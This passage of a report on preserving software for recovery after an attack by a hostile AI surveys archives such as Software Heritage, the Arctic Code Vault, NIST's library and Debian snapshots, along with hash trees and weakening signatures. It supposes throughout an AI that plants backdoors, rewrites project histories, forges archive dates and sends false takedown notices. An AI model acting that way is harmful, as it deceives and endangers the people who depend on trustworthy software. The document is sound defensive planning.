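Free software is easy to archive because its licences let anyone copy it, but many offices and control rooms run on Windows, which users have to activate to confirm that they have a licence. People could once activate an offline computer through an automated telephone line, but in December 2025 Microsoft replaced the line with a website where a person has to sign in. The computer itself can stay offline, but customers need a second device with an internet connection, according to a Microsoft manager cited in Windows Report's *Microsoft Kills Offline Phone-Based Windows Activation, Moves Fully Online Now*. After an attack by a hostile AI, there might be no connected device that anyone trusted and no Microsoft server for it to reach.

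Large organisations can run an activation server on their own network. Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* explains that Microsoft has to activate this server first. The server then activates desktop computers only after at least 25 machines have contacted it within 30 days, and each activation lasts 180 days. An archive could include a server that Microsoft had already activated, but after years in a vault it would need testing before anyone relied on it. Windows generally keeps running without activation, with some features turned off, but some other programs refuse to start.

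Programs that run partly on their maker's computers are harder to archive, because the customer has never had a complete copy. An archivist could store a simpler offline program that does the same job, along with the customer's data in a format that program can open. Otherwise the maker would have to supply the software that runs on its servers, which might depend on a dozen other cloud services.

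American officials have begun to plan for part of this. In May 2026 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, advised infrastructure operators to identify recovery steps that depend on licensing servers and to prepare for weeks or months without cloud tools or help from suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA also asked equipment makers to remove barriers to isolation and recovery. None of this is binding, and CISA wrote it with a war between states in mind, after which suppliers would presumably return.

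Some customers already have source code held in escrow. The maker deposits the code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if, for example, the maker goes bankrupt. For a recovery seed, the contract would also have to allow release after a widespread attack without the maker's confirmation, because the maker might be unreachable. The deposit should include everything needed to build the program, and someone should have already built it on a disconnected machine, because source code alone could take months to turn into a working program.

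Even if the archive holds the source code for a device's firmware, people may be unable to install a corrected version, because many devices accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer would have to deposit its signing key in the archive or provide a physical switch that turns off the signature check. The switch seems safer, provided that nobody can operate it remotely, because an attacker who stole the key could sign malicious firmware for every device that accepts it.

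Contracts would also have to let a custodian keep copies indefinitely, let people run them on more machines than the customer paid for, and provide a version that needs no activation. Makers would worry about piracy, but they might accept a sealed copy that people could open only in a declared emergency. Copyright law may need to change too. In the United States, the owner of a copy of a program may make a backup, but many licences say that the customer does not own the copy. A separate rule forbids bypassing technical locks, with limited exceptions. The law matters more before a catastrophe than after one, when few people would worry about being sued, because a library or company is unlikely to build an archive that it could be sued for.

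### Instructions on paper

The first instructions have to be on paper, because any computer used to display them would be suspect. An AI that controlled the machine could change a single command in the instructions for checking a file, and readers would have no original to compare it with. The Australian Signals Directorate already tells operators to keep a printed copy of their isolation plans, and NIST recommends printing documents such as wiring diagrams, network diagrams and descriptions of how a plant's controls should behave.

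Debian 13's source code would fill tens of millions of pages at 3,000 characters a page, so paper can't hold everything. The printed part should cover what people need before they have a computer they trust: what is on each disc or tape, how to connect the reader, how to start the first machine, which settings to change and what should appear on the screen. It should also describe the storage format in enough detail for a programmer to write a new reading program if the stored one fails.

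Hashes take up little room on paper, since a common kind is 64 characters long. If a file on the disc lists the hash of every other file, the printed instructions need only the hash of that list.

### A small seed or a complete copy

The archive could hold a complete working system, or a few basic tools and the source code to build everything else after the attack. Guix, a Linux system, traditionally starts from about 250 MB of compiled tools. Its developers consider even that nearly impossible to inspect, and they earlier estimated that more conventional Linux systems needed about 550 MB. People can also build a compiler in stages from a program small enough to check by hand, such as the 357-byte program in *wip-full-source-bootstrap* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2021). However, live-bootstrap, a project that takes this approach, still needs another computer to prepare the first step.

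The comparison below uses Guix's 250 MB and Debian 13's sizes for the rest. The times are rough guesses.

| | Minimal seed | Complete copy |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs | 250 MB | 126 GB |
| Source code | 114 GB | 114 GB |
| Time until a first server works | Days, or weeks if builds fail | About an hour |
| What people have to trust | The basic tools, the source code they build, and the hardware | Every compiled program they install, and the hardware |

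The minimal seed saves only about half the space, because it still needs all the source code. Its main advantage is that far fewer compiled programs have to be clean. It doesn't protect against malicious source code, since even a sound compiler will compile any backdoor the source contains.

An archive has room for both the complete copy and the minimal seed, which suit different stages of a rebuild. Hospitals and power stations could not wait weeks for a compiler, so people would probably install the complete copy first, on machines with no outside connection. Meanwhile, programmers could build replacements from the minimal seed, starting with the programs that would later need a network connection.

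## What existing public archives hold

The oldest copies in a recovery archive have to come from people who made them at the time. Several public archives made such copies for other purposes, such as preserving source code as part of culture or helping investigators examine seized computers, and each could contribute something to a recovery archive.

### How Software Heritage collects source code

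Software Heritage is a non-profit archive that Inria, a French research institute, launched in 2016 in collaboration with UNESCO. Its staff try to collect all published source code and the record of past changes to it. Software Heritage (2026) counted 28 billion files in March 2026. Stefano Zacchiroli, who founded the archive with Roberto Di Cosmo, estimated in *Software Heritage* (2026) that the files take up about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) after compression. That is roughly 17,500 times the size of Debian 13's source code. Di Cosmo (2026), in *Software Heritage*, gives a figure of about 3 petabytes, which may include more than the files themselves.

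Software Heritage collects source code automatically, as its *Software Architecture Overview* explains. Programs called listers fetch lists of projects from code hosts (websites where programmers keep their source code) and from package repositories such as Debian's. A scheduler picks which project to visit next, partly by how active it is and when it was last visited. A loader then downloads the project and converts it to the single format the archive uses for every source.

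That format is a graph of records linked by hashes. The archive stores each distinct file once, under a hash of its contents, so a licence text that appears in a million projects takes up the space of one copy. A folder's record lists the names and hashes of its files, and the folder's own hash is computed from that list. The record of a commit (one saved change to a project) contains the hashes of the project's main folder and the previous commit. The top record, a snapshot, lists the project's releases and lines of development as they stood when the loader visited.

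Zacchiroli shows how this works for a tiny program. On its first visit, in February 2018, the archive found three commits and one release. It found nothing new 50 minutes later, so it recorded the time of the second visit and linked it to the existing snapshot. By the third visit, the project had published a commit that moved the source code into a new folder. The archive added that commit, the new folder records and a new snapshot, but did not store unchanged files again.

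The links are useful for a rebuild because each hash depends on all the hashes below it. Changing one letter in an old file changes the hashes of the file, its folder, its commit, every later commit and the snapshot. A person with the snapshot's 40-character hash on paper could therefore check a whole project and its history. However, these identifiers use SHA-1, an old hash function that attackers can sometimes defeat.

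Some of the hashes are already on paper. Software Heritage advises researchers to include in their articles the identifier of the code they used, and anyone with a copy of the code can compute the same identifier without contacting the archive. Printed journals in libraries may therefore hold hashes from before any AI could have tampered with the software. These hashes mostly cover research programs, and people would need other software first.

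Repeated visits also reveal when somebody has rewritten a project's history. Software Heritage's *Activity Report 2025* describes a study that compared visits and found over 8.7 million such alterations in more than 1.2 million public repositories (a repository is a project's files and the record of changes to them). Some were harmless, but others removed passwords and keys or changed a project's licence. The archive still had the original versions. If a hostile AI rewrote the history of a project on GitHub, the same comparison could expose it, as long as Software Heritage had visited beforehand and the AI had not also broken into the archive.

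The hashes do not protect the dates of visits, though. In Zacchiroli's example, the first two visits share a snapshot and therefore a hash, so the hash cannot cover the time of the visit. An intruder who controlled the main archive might be able to add a false visit dated 2021 and link it to a malicious version of a program. Every file would still match its hash, so only somebody with a separate record from 2021 could tell that the visit had never happened.

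### What people could not get from it

Software Heritage collects source code and keeps compiled programs only when they happen to be in a repository, so people would need to get a compiler from somewhere else. The archive works well for people who already have the tools to build software. According to Di Cosmo, since 2019 Guix has fetched source code from Software Heritage whenever the usual location fails, then continued building.

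At the end of 2025, Software Heritage's staff were still preparing to collect from crates.io and Maven Central, the main package repositories for Rust and Java. Many of those packages also exist on GitHub, which Software Heritage does collect, but the published package can differ from the code on GitHub. In the XZ attack, the attacker put the script that activated the backdoor in the published package but not in the source repository.

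Software Heritage's staff also do not inspect or filter what they collect, because nobody can predict which projects will matter later. The archive presumably holds Jia Tan's malicious versions of XZ Utils alongside the good ones. A file's presence there is evidence that it existed by some date, but not that it is free of malicious code.

Getting software out of the Software Heritage archive could be the hardest part of using it. A raw copy of the file storage would contain 28 billion files named by hash, with the real names and folders in a separate database. To reassemble one project, a program has to follow the links and collect each piece. Software Heritage warns that this can take hours or even days for a very large project with its history. Software Heritage's *Mirror Operations* describes a complete working copy as a system of dozens of interrelated services. After an attack, people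 would need a roomful of trusted computers to extract anything from an archive that was meant to help them get trusted computers. A seed should therefore contain ordinary folders of selected projects, extracted in advance.

### Its copies are all online

Software Heritage keeps the main copy of its archive on its own machines at Rocquencourt, near Paris, and another on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to its *Archive copies*. Its *Service urls* also lists storage at Amazon. So two of the three locations are commercial clouds, which a hostile AI would have many other reasons to attack.

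In *Beyond backup*, Martinelli quotes Zacchiroli's warning that a software bug "or worse" could destroy every copy under Software Heritage's own control. The founders are therefore recruiting other institutions to run mirrors, which are full copies that Software Heritage could not delete or alter.

ENEA, the Italian agency for new technologies and energy, opened the first mirror of the Software Heritage archive in December 2023. GRNET, a Greek public company that runs networks for universities, opened a second in 2025. IMDEA Software (2026), a research institute in Madrid, announced an agreement in January 2026 to set up a third. In February, Software Heritage (2026) still described the Madrid mirror as planned and one at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany as forthcoming.

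In Software Heritage's *Roberto Di Cosmo on software sovereignty* (2026), Di Cosmo calls the policy behind the mirrors "computational biodiversity". Mirrors should be in different countries and use different technologies, so that a flaw in one storage system does not endanger every copy. This would also help against a hostile AI, which would need a separate way into each system.

The policy is only partly in effect. Mirror operators may choose their own technology, but Software Heritage strongly recommends that they start with a ready-made installation of its software. GRNET's mirror stores its files differently from the main archive, but both use the Cassandra database program, and GRNET uses SoftwareHeritage's programs to copy files into its mirror. A flaw in Cassandra or the copying programs could expose both archives to attack. The reuse is understandable, because writing a second set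 of programs for 28 billion files would be a large job for an institution running a mirror as a public service.

Mirrors also follow the main archive closely, usually with a delay of less than a few hours, according to Software Heritage's *Mirror Network*. Anything false that an intruder adds to the main archive, including a visit with a false date, will probably reach the mirrors the same day. Deletions spread differently. Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* sets the policy that an online mirror should quickly hide its copy of anything the main archive removes for legal reasons, but keep that copy until the operator has reviewed the case. An AI that sent convincing removal notices could therefore make software disappear from view, but the operators would still have it.

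The mirrors are all connected to the internet because they need to receive updates and serve readers. Software Heritage's documentation of its copies does not mention an offline one. The network therefore protects much better against losing a company, a data centre or a government's goodwill than against an intruder who can attack every connected machine at once. The mirrors may still help against such an intruder, since altering all of them unnoticed would take more work than altering one.

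Software Heritage (2025) reports that GRNET has agreed to support its mirror for three years from May 2025, using its own resources, and is looking for other funding. Although three years is normal for a research project, it is short for an archive that people might need in 2045.

### How long an offline copy would take

Somebody could make an offline copy of Software Heritage, but it might take months. GRNET's first full copy, of just over 20 billion files, took 12 months, whereas a line that carries 10 gigabits a second should transfer 2 petabytes in about 19 days.

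That works out at roughly 630 files a second. At an average of about 80 kilobytes a file, GRNET received about 50 megabytes a second, or 4% of what the 10-gigabit line could carry. The small size of most files probably explains much of the gap. Half of them are under 4 kilobytes, according to Software Heritage's *Winery backend* (2025), and a file of four lines takes about as much work to find, send and record as a file of four thousand. The main archive's storage also sets a limit. Its designers asked for at least 3,000 files and 100 megabytes a second, and at exactly 100 megabytes a second, 2 petabytes would take 231 days.

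Copying larger pieces would be faster. The Winery storage system packs small files into containers of about 100 gigabytes, which do not change once they are full. There would be about 20,000 containers, and staff at Rocquencourt could copy them to tape without looking up each file. The copies would fit on 50 of IBM's 40-terabyte cartridges. An archivist would also need the database of names and links, and the software to read the containers and the database.

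Later copies would be much smaller because the archive never stores the same file twice, so the custodian of an offline copy would have to add only the new files. The archive grew from about 25 billion files in August 2025 to 28 billion in March 2026. A year is a reasonable time to wait for the first copy if nothing goes wrong in the meantime, but the copying would have to start before an attack looks likely.

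Storing only the hashes offline would be cheaper. The hashes of all 28 billion files, at 32 bytes each, would take up about 900 gigabytes, or nine 100-gigabyte discs. If a file's hash is on a list from December 2026, the file existed by then, and no AI can have changed it since. People could then use files from an online mirror they did not otherwise trust, by checking them against the list. Researchers have been able to download the archive's graph since at least 2019, so some of them may still have old lists of this kind on disk.

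### The GitHub Arctic Code Vault

Di Cosmo estimates that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts about three quarters of the world's public software. On 2 February 2020 GitHub copied its active public repositories, and in July its partners stored the copy on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. This copy is much closer to a recovery seed in one way, because it has been offline since 2020.

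GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* gives the selection rules. A repository qualified if it met any one of these conditions:

- someone had changed it between 13 November 2019, when GitHub announced the project, and 2 February 2020
- it had at least one star (a mark of interest from a user) and someone had changed it in the year before the copy
- it had at least 250 stars, whether or not anyone was still working on it

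The result was 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, or about 113 gigabytes a reel. Evans counted 188 reels by September 2022. Most of the data is compressed and stored as frames of QR codes, like the ones people scan with a phone. To recover a file, someone needs a computer to photograph or scan the frames, decode the patterns and decompress the data.

Each reel also carries an index and a guide that people can read without a computer, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish. The guide explains how to recover the data. In 2022 GitHub added the Tech Tree, a collection of mostly readable works about how people make and use software and computers. The subjects GitHub had announced for it included microprocessors, networking, electronics and pre-industrial technologies. Evans mentions copies of Wikipedia in all five languages and of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each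 other's questions. GitHub wanted to reach readers centuries from now who might not know what software is. Survivors of an attack next year would know, but they would have lost the websites where they look things up, so Stack Overflow might be among the most useful things in the mine.

#### What the vault lacks

The copy contains only the latest version of each project's default branch, the main line of development. It has no record of earlier changes, so nobody could review a project one change at a time as Collin did with XZ Utils. The default branch is also often work in progress. Many projects fix bugs in their stable releases on other branches, and a programmer who unpacked the default branch might find that a half-finished change had broken the program when the copy was made.

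GitHub left out binaries (compiled programs, images and other files that are not text) larger than 100 kilobytes, except from repositories with at least 250 stars. Some ready-made tools may therefore be on the film, but nobody chose them to form a working set. According to GitHub's *FAQ*, the vault holds a project's dependencies only if they were inside its repository or were themselves open-source projects on GitHub.

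A basic component such as XZ Utils could easily be missing from the vault. In early 2020 Collin kept the main repository on his own server, so the vault contains the program only if somebody else had put a copy on GitHub and that copy met one of the three conditions. A seed must include all of its software's direct and indirect dependencies, and selection rules based on stars and recent activity cannot guarantee that.

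The vault also has none of the fixes that came after February 2020, and GitHub cannot change what is on the film.

The archive's date is still a great advantage, because no AI in 2020 could have planted a backdoor. In the five months between the copy and the deposit, the data passed through the computers of GitHub and of Piql, the Norwegian company that makes the film, but only human intruders could have tampered with the data then.

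#### Whether GitHub made a second copy

GitHub said it would review the programme every five years and might then take another copy. The first review was due in 2025, but there is no sign that it led to anything. In November 2025 GitHub's FAQ still described only the 2020 copy, and in June 2026 the latest post on GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* blog page was still Evans's from September 2022. Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard* describes a delivery by more than 25 organisations in February 2026 but does not name GitHub as one of them.

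GitHub may have reviewed the programme and decided against a new copy without announcing it, which its promise allowed. For a recovery seed, the missed opportunity was probably in 2023, when a new copy would have had almost four more years of fixes and drivers than the first and nearly the same protection from its date. A new copy now would still be worth having, but people would have to check it far more carefully.

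#### The Greatest Hits and the mine's new owner

GitHub also put 17,000 of its most popular and most depended-upon repositories on film, using an algorithm that ranked them by star count and by how many other projects relied on them. It gave these "Greatest Hits" to three libraries on three continents. This selection is better for a rebuild than the millions of repositories on Svalbard, since code that thousands of programs need is more likely to matter than most of the others. The reels are also easier to reach, because in an emergency it is simpler to deal with a librarian than with the operator of a mine at 78 degrees north.

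The mine's storage chamber belongs to the Arctic World Archive, which Piql began in 2017 with the Norwegian state's mining company on Svalbard. The archive says it became an independent non-profit foundation in 2025. This should make it a better custodian, because the reels no longer depend so directly on one technology company staying in business. It also accepts deposits from other organisations, so anyone who had assembled a recovery seed could ask to store a copy there. GitHub says the public cannot access the code it deposited there. The foundation's stated aims are neutrality and permanence, which do not establish who may retrieve a reel in a crisis or how quickly, so a depositor would need to settle both in the contract.

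### Commercial software at NIST

Both archives described so far hold mainly free software. The largest official collection of commercial software is NIST's National Software Reference Library. NIST has gathered software for it since about 2000 and keeps the original packages.

The library exists to save investigators time. Most of the files on a computer seized by police belong to the operating system and ordinary programs. NIST computes the hash of every file in each product it collects and publishes the hashes in a list that it updates every few months. An investigator's software compares the files on the seized disk with the list and skips any that match, leaving the files that somebody created or changed.

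The public can download the file hashes from NIST's National Software Reference Library but not the programs, for copyright reasons. After an attack by a hostile AI, the hashes might be more useful than the programs. For example, if a power company found a Windows installation disc from 2019 in a cupboard, and somebody had kept NIST's 2019 hash list offline, the company could check every file on the disc against the list. If they all matched, the disc would hold the same files as the copy NIST bought or was given, which would rule out changes made only to the company's disc.

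A match would not show that Microsoft's product was clean when it left Microsoft. NIST describes the files as known, meaning it can trace where they came from, and the list includes some hacking tools. A file with no match is not necessarily suspicious either, because makers release updates constantly and NIST cannot collect them all. Such a library also gets harder to build as more products move to their makers' servers.

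NIST would need agreements with software makers before it could supply programs as well as hashes, and it would still face the activation problems that make commercial software hard to archive anywhere. But a government that wanted to archive commercial software would do better to extend this collection than to start another.

### Debian's snapshot service

The most useful archive for a seed is probably snapshot.debian.org, a website where Debian's volunteers have kept copies of the whole Debian collection since 2005. It takes in new versions several times a day and deletes almost nothing. A user can pick a date, such as 1 January 2022, and install Debian exactly as it was then.

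Debian's snapshot service holds both source code and compiled packages, so it has the ready-to-run compilers that Software Heritage lacks. The packages from a given date are also meant to work together, because Debian had already worked out which versions depended on which. The ladder of copies requires one complete system for each year from 2022 to 2025, and Debian's service could supply all four in a few days. At 100 megabytes a second, a 5.6-terabyte copy would take under 16 hours to download, but in practice it would take longer because the service limits download speeds.

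Anyone restoring software from snapshot.debian.org has to choose the right date, because the archive also keeps compromised versions. A copy of Debian's testing distribution from mid-March 2024 would include the XZ backdoor.

The service has always been online, so its old packages carry the same risk of replacement as the old releases on the XZ website. Debian's signatures reduce this risk considerably. Debian signs a list that leads, through further lists of hashes, to every package in the collection on a given day. To change one package from 2022, an intruder would also have to change the lists and sign them again with Debian's secret key from that time. A hostile AI might have stolen the key, but it still could not alter copies that it could not reach. Many people still have Debian installation discs that they made years ago, and an archivist can compare the packages on those discs with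 the downloaded ones.

### Using the archives together

No archive here combines compiled programs, an early capture date and offline storage, but an archivist could come close to this combination by using one archive to check another. Most of the seed would come from Debian's service, which has complete systems for each year. The archivist could check it against the Arctic Code Vault, whose film copy of a program's 2020 source code would be unchanged even if an AI had altered that code on every connected server.

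To check the online history, an archivist would ask one of the three libraries for permission to scan part of a Greatest Hits reel, decode a few important projects and compare them with the Software Heritage versions from when GitHub made its copy. The comparison has to go file by file because the hash of a project's main folder can differ even without tampering. GitHub's copies on Svalbard, for example, have a list of contributors added to each project. If all the program files match, the online history is probably sound up to the date of GitHub's copy, and the archivist can concentrate on later changes.

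This would take a few people some months, and they would have to do it before an attack, while the computers running the comparison are still reasonably trustworthy. The table compares the archives as they are now.

| | Software Heritage | Arctic Code Vault | NIST's library | Debian's snapshot service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture date | Repeated visits since 2015 | 2 February 2020 | Many dates since about 2000 | Several times a day since 2005 |
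| Source or binaries | Source, with a few binaries | Source, with some binaries | Mostly compiled commercial programs | Both |
| Online or offline | Online, partly in commercial clouds | Offline on film | Original packages in storage, hashes online | Online |
| History | Full record of changes | None | Successive versions of some products | Every version that Debian published |
| Independent copies | Two mirrors, with two more on the way in early 2026 | 17,000 top projects in three libraries | Hashes only, wherever people have kept old lists | Parts, on old installation discs |
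| Access in an emergency | Needs a working network or mirror, and is slow for large projects | Needs permission, a scanner and a trip to Svalbard or a library | Needs NIST's cooperation | Needs a working network, unless someone has already made a copy |

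## Checking the copies when they are made

The best time to gather evidence that a copy is clean is when it is made, while other copies are easy to find and most computers are probably sound. An archivist would get each file from several places, compare the copies and hash them. People who vouch for the result would then sign the hashes, establish the date, and store the hashes where no single attacker could change them all.

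### Getting each file by more than one route

Suppose an archivist wants a Debian installation disc from January 2022. They could download it from Debian, get a second copy from a university abroad that has kept old releases, and borrow a disc that somebody made at the time. A program can then compare all three, byte by byte.

Routes are independent only if an attacker would have to tamper with each one separately. Two websites that copy the same server every night count as one route, and so do two downloads through the same office router. An attacker might also send altered files only to people known to be building an archive, so some copies should come from people who got them for reasons unrelated to the archive.

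Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker has altered the file on any one route. With three independent routes, the chance that all three copies have been altered is one in a million. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that the file was malicious when its maker published it, every route would deliver that same file, and the total risk stays at about 0.1% whether the archivist uses three routes or thirty. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it makes sense to stop at two or three good routes and put the remaining effort into examining how the maker built the program.

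When copies differ, the cause will usually be a scratched disc or a slightly different release. The archivist should still keep every version, because an altered copy may be the first sign of an attack.

### One hash for the whole archive

An archive may contain millions of files, and nobody can print millions of hashes in a newspaper. A hash tree combines them into one, much as Software Heritage's linked hashes do for a single project. For four files, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

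1. Hash each file, which gives four hashes: a, b, c and d.
2. Join a and b into one piece of text and hash that, which gives ab. Do the same with c and d, which gives cd.
3. Join ab and cd and hash the result, which gives the top hash.

Changing one letter of file C changes c, which changes cd, which changes the top hash. A 64-character top hash is therefore enough to check all four files for changes, and would also be enough for four billion files.

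A tree also lets people check one file without having the rest. Someone with only file C needs two more hashes, d and ab. They hash C, join the result with d to compute cd, join ab with cd to compute the top hash, and compare it with the printed one. The number of extra hashes grows slowly as files are added. Checking one of Software Heritage's 28 billion files this way would take 35 extra hashes, or about a kilobyte. With a plain list of hashes, it would take the whole 900-gigabyte list.

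After an attack, a custodian could give a hospital one program and its 35 hashes, and the hospital could check the program against a newspaper in the nearest library. The American company Surety began a similar practice in 1995, printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times*. To change such a record, an attacker would have to alter paper copies in many buildings.

The newspaper also establishes a date. If the issue of 12 December 2026 contains the top hash, every file in the tree existed by that day. Online timestamping services do the same more quickly by signing a hash together with the time, but an attacker who steals a service's key can sign a hash with any date.

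The top hash should appear in newspapers in several countries, and each custodian should keep it on paper. Someone has to buy a printed copy of each newspaper and check the hash, because an intruder in the newspaper's computers could have changed it before printing. Several custodians should also sign the top hash, so that later readers know who vouched for it.

### How a weak hash function could let a malicious file in

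All of these checks fail if an attacker can make a malicious file with the same hash as a good one. An attacker can try to do this in two ways.

In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts with someone else's file and looks for a different file with the same hash. In a collision attack, the attacker creates both files and can use any two different files that have the same hash. Collisions are much easier to find, for the same reason that a class of 30 probably includes two people with the same birthday but nobody with yours. For an n-bit hash, finding a second preimage by trial and error takes about 2^n attempts, and finding a collision takes about 2^(n/2).

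For SHA-1, whose hashes are 160 bits long, finding a second file that matches a given file's hash (a second preimage) takes about 2^160 attempts by brute force, while finding any two files with the same hash (a collision) takes about 2^80. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found a collision in about 2^63 attempts and published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on SHA-1.

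An attacker who arrives after the capture date has to match the hash of a file that someone else wrote, which requires a second preimage. But an attacker who can submit files beforehand needs only a collision, meaning a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash. They contribute the harmless file to a project, reviewers read and approve it, and the archivist prints its hash. Years later the attacker swaps in the malicious file, and the hash still matches. Both files would contain meaningless bytes, which would look odd in source code but not in a picture or a compressed test file.

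This matters for Software Heritage, because anyone with a free GitHub account can get a file into its archive. Its identifiers, called SWHIDs, are based on SHA-1. SWHIDs became an international standard on 23 April 2025, according to Software Heritage's *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard* (2026).

In *Version 2 of SWHID, ISO/IEC 18670:2025?*, a post to a mailing list on reproducible builds, Arch Linux developer kpcyrd (2026) objected that the new standard relied on a hash function NIST had begun to retire in 2011, and asked whether anyone was working on a replacement. Dellaiera (2026) replied that a SWHID is a hash of a file's type and length as well as its contents, which makes known collision attacks harder to apply. Dellaiera also argued that SWHIDs are meant to identify software, not to resist attackers, and that their version number allows for a stronger function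 later.

The argument about type and length holds for the two PDFs from 2017, because their collision was computed without that extra text in front. But an attacker who computes a new collision can include the type and length in the calculation and make both files equally long. The argument about purpose is reasonable for a researcher citing code, but in a recovery seed the identifiers would serve as protection against an attacker.

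The software uses a version of SHA-1 that detects collision attacks and stops without computing a hash, so a file made that way gets no identifier. Zacchiroli (2026), who helped write the standard, nevertheless replied that kpcyrd was "fully right" about the need for a second version with a stronger hash. The software detects only known attacks, as SWHID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* acknowledges, and AI may find others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview improved attacks on SHA-1, though by less than a factor of ten.

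#### The second version

In March 2026, Di Cosmo released an experimental program for the second version of SWHID and asked for comments (*SWHID v2 exploration*, Di Cosmo, 2026). Two weeks later Di Cosmo reported broad agreement on SHA-256, with some doubts about its speed. Alexios Zavras of Intel, who computes thousands of hashes a day, wanted the faster BLAKE3, published in 2020. Zacchiroli preferred SHA-256 because people have spent longer trying to break it. Zacchiroli's argument seems stronger for an archive that has to last decades, because an archivist hashes each file only a few times and speed matters less.

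They also discussed how to write the hashes down, which matters when they are kept on paper. A SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters in the usual notation and only 43 in a more compact one. But the compact notation mixes capital and small letters, and Nicolas Dandrimont of Software Heritage noted that the usual one avoids confusing 0 with O or 1 with l. Another participant, Miguel Colom, suggested adding a few check digits to catch typing errors. After an attack, this would help people tell a mistyped hash from a tampered file, since either would cause a mismatch.

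An archivist can hash every file now with both SHA-256 and SHA3-256, which has a different design, without waiting for the new standard. An attacker would then need two files that match under both functions. Changing hash functions later means reading every file again, and archivists have to do that before the old function fails, while they can still tell which file is the original.

SHA-1 identifiers in old journals are still useful. If a journal printed one in 2019, an AI that did not exist then would need a second preimage to replace the file. The remaining risk is that a person prepared a collision before 2019.

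### Why signatures age faster than hashes

Unlike a hash, a signature depends on a secret key, which an attacker might steal or compute from the public key. Anyone who gets the secret key can sign any file with any date, so every signature made with that key becomes doubtful.

Confidence in a signature scheme can disappear quickly. Experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, as a candidate for an American standard. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher at Anthropic, found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this would take about three hours and 42 minutes on one large server. An archivist who had signed an archive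 with HAWK-256 in June could no longer have relied on the signature by August. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

RSA, a much older scheme, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. On 19 September 2026 Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number. Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

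This result does not affect the RSA keys of 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 bits that people use today. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit key, the size somebody had factored 16 days earlier, is about as strong as a 74-bit secret key. The usual estimate for a 2,048-bit RSA key is 112 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work, so breaking a 2,048-bit key in the same way would take about 275 billion times as long. But in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents made it cheaper to forge signatures with 1,024-bit keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Many signatures on software from the 2000s use keys of that size and are now weak evidence that a copy is genuine.

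#### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

There is more doubt about elliptic curves, a newer kind of cryptography with shorter keys. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said they did not include NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers, such as the signature scheme ML-DSA.

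Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from advice that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published three days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves such as P-256 and Ed25519 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for such curves but still allowed 3,072-bit RSA and the larger curve P-384 for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency already preferred 3,072-bit RSA and P-384. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

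An archivist can check every signature on the capture date, write down the result, and afterwards rely on hashes kept in physical custody. Debian signed its 2022 package lists with 4,096-bit RSA keys, and no published attack comes close to breaking them. If an AI broke one of the keys in 2030, it could forge a copy of Debian from 2022 with a valid signature, but the hash of that copy would not match the one printed in a newspaper in 2026.

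People would still need signatures during a rebuild, because a programmer who fixes a flaw has to send the fix to places that have no printed hash for it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends combining schemes that are based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. Custodians could sign with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. SLH-DSA is also a NIST standard, but it relies only on hash functions.

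### SolarWinds, where the source code was clean

Comparing copies, checking hashes and verifying signatures would not have detected the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Intruders, whom the American government later identified as Russian intelligence, had entered the company's systems by September 2019. In February 2020 they installed a small program on the computer that built Orion. CrowdStrike, a security firm SolarWinds hired to investigate, named the program SUNSPOT.

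SUNSPOT checked every second whether the computer had started building Orion. When it had, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, waited for the compiler to finish, and put the original file back. Before the swap, it compared hashes to confirm the file was the expected version, since a mismatch could have caused an error that the developers would notice.

The backdoor was in Orion's source code only for the few minutes of each build, so anyone who read the source would have found nothing. SolarWinds then signed the finished program with its real key and sent it out as an ordinary update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it between March and June 2020. An archivist who had fetched that update by three routes would have received three identical copies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a break-in to its own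 systems.

### Building the program again

Building the program again on a different computer and comparing the results can catch such an attack. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always give the same program, bit for bit. Rebuilding Orion from the clean source file would have produced a program with a different hash from the one on SolarWinds' website. Only SolarWinds could have done this, because Orion's source was secret. The company has since begun to build its software on separate systems and compare the results.

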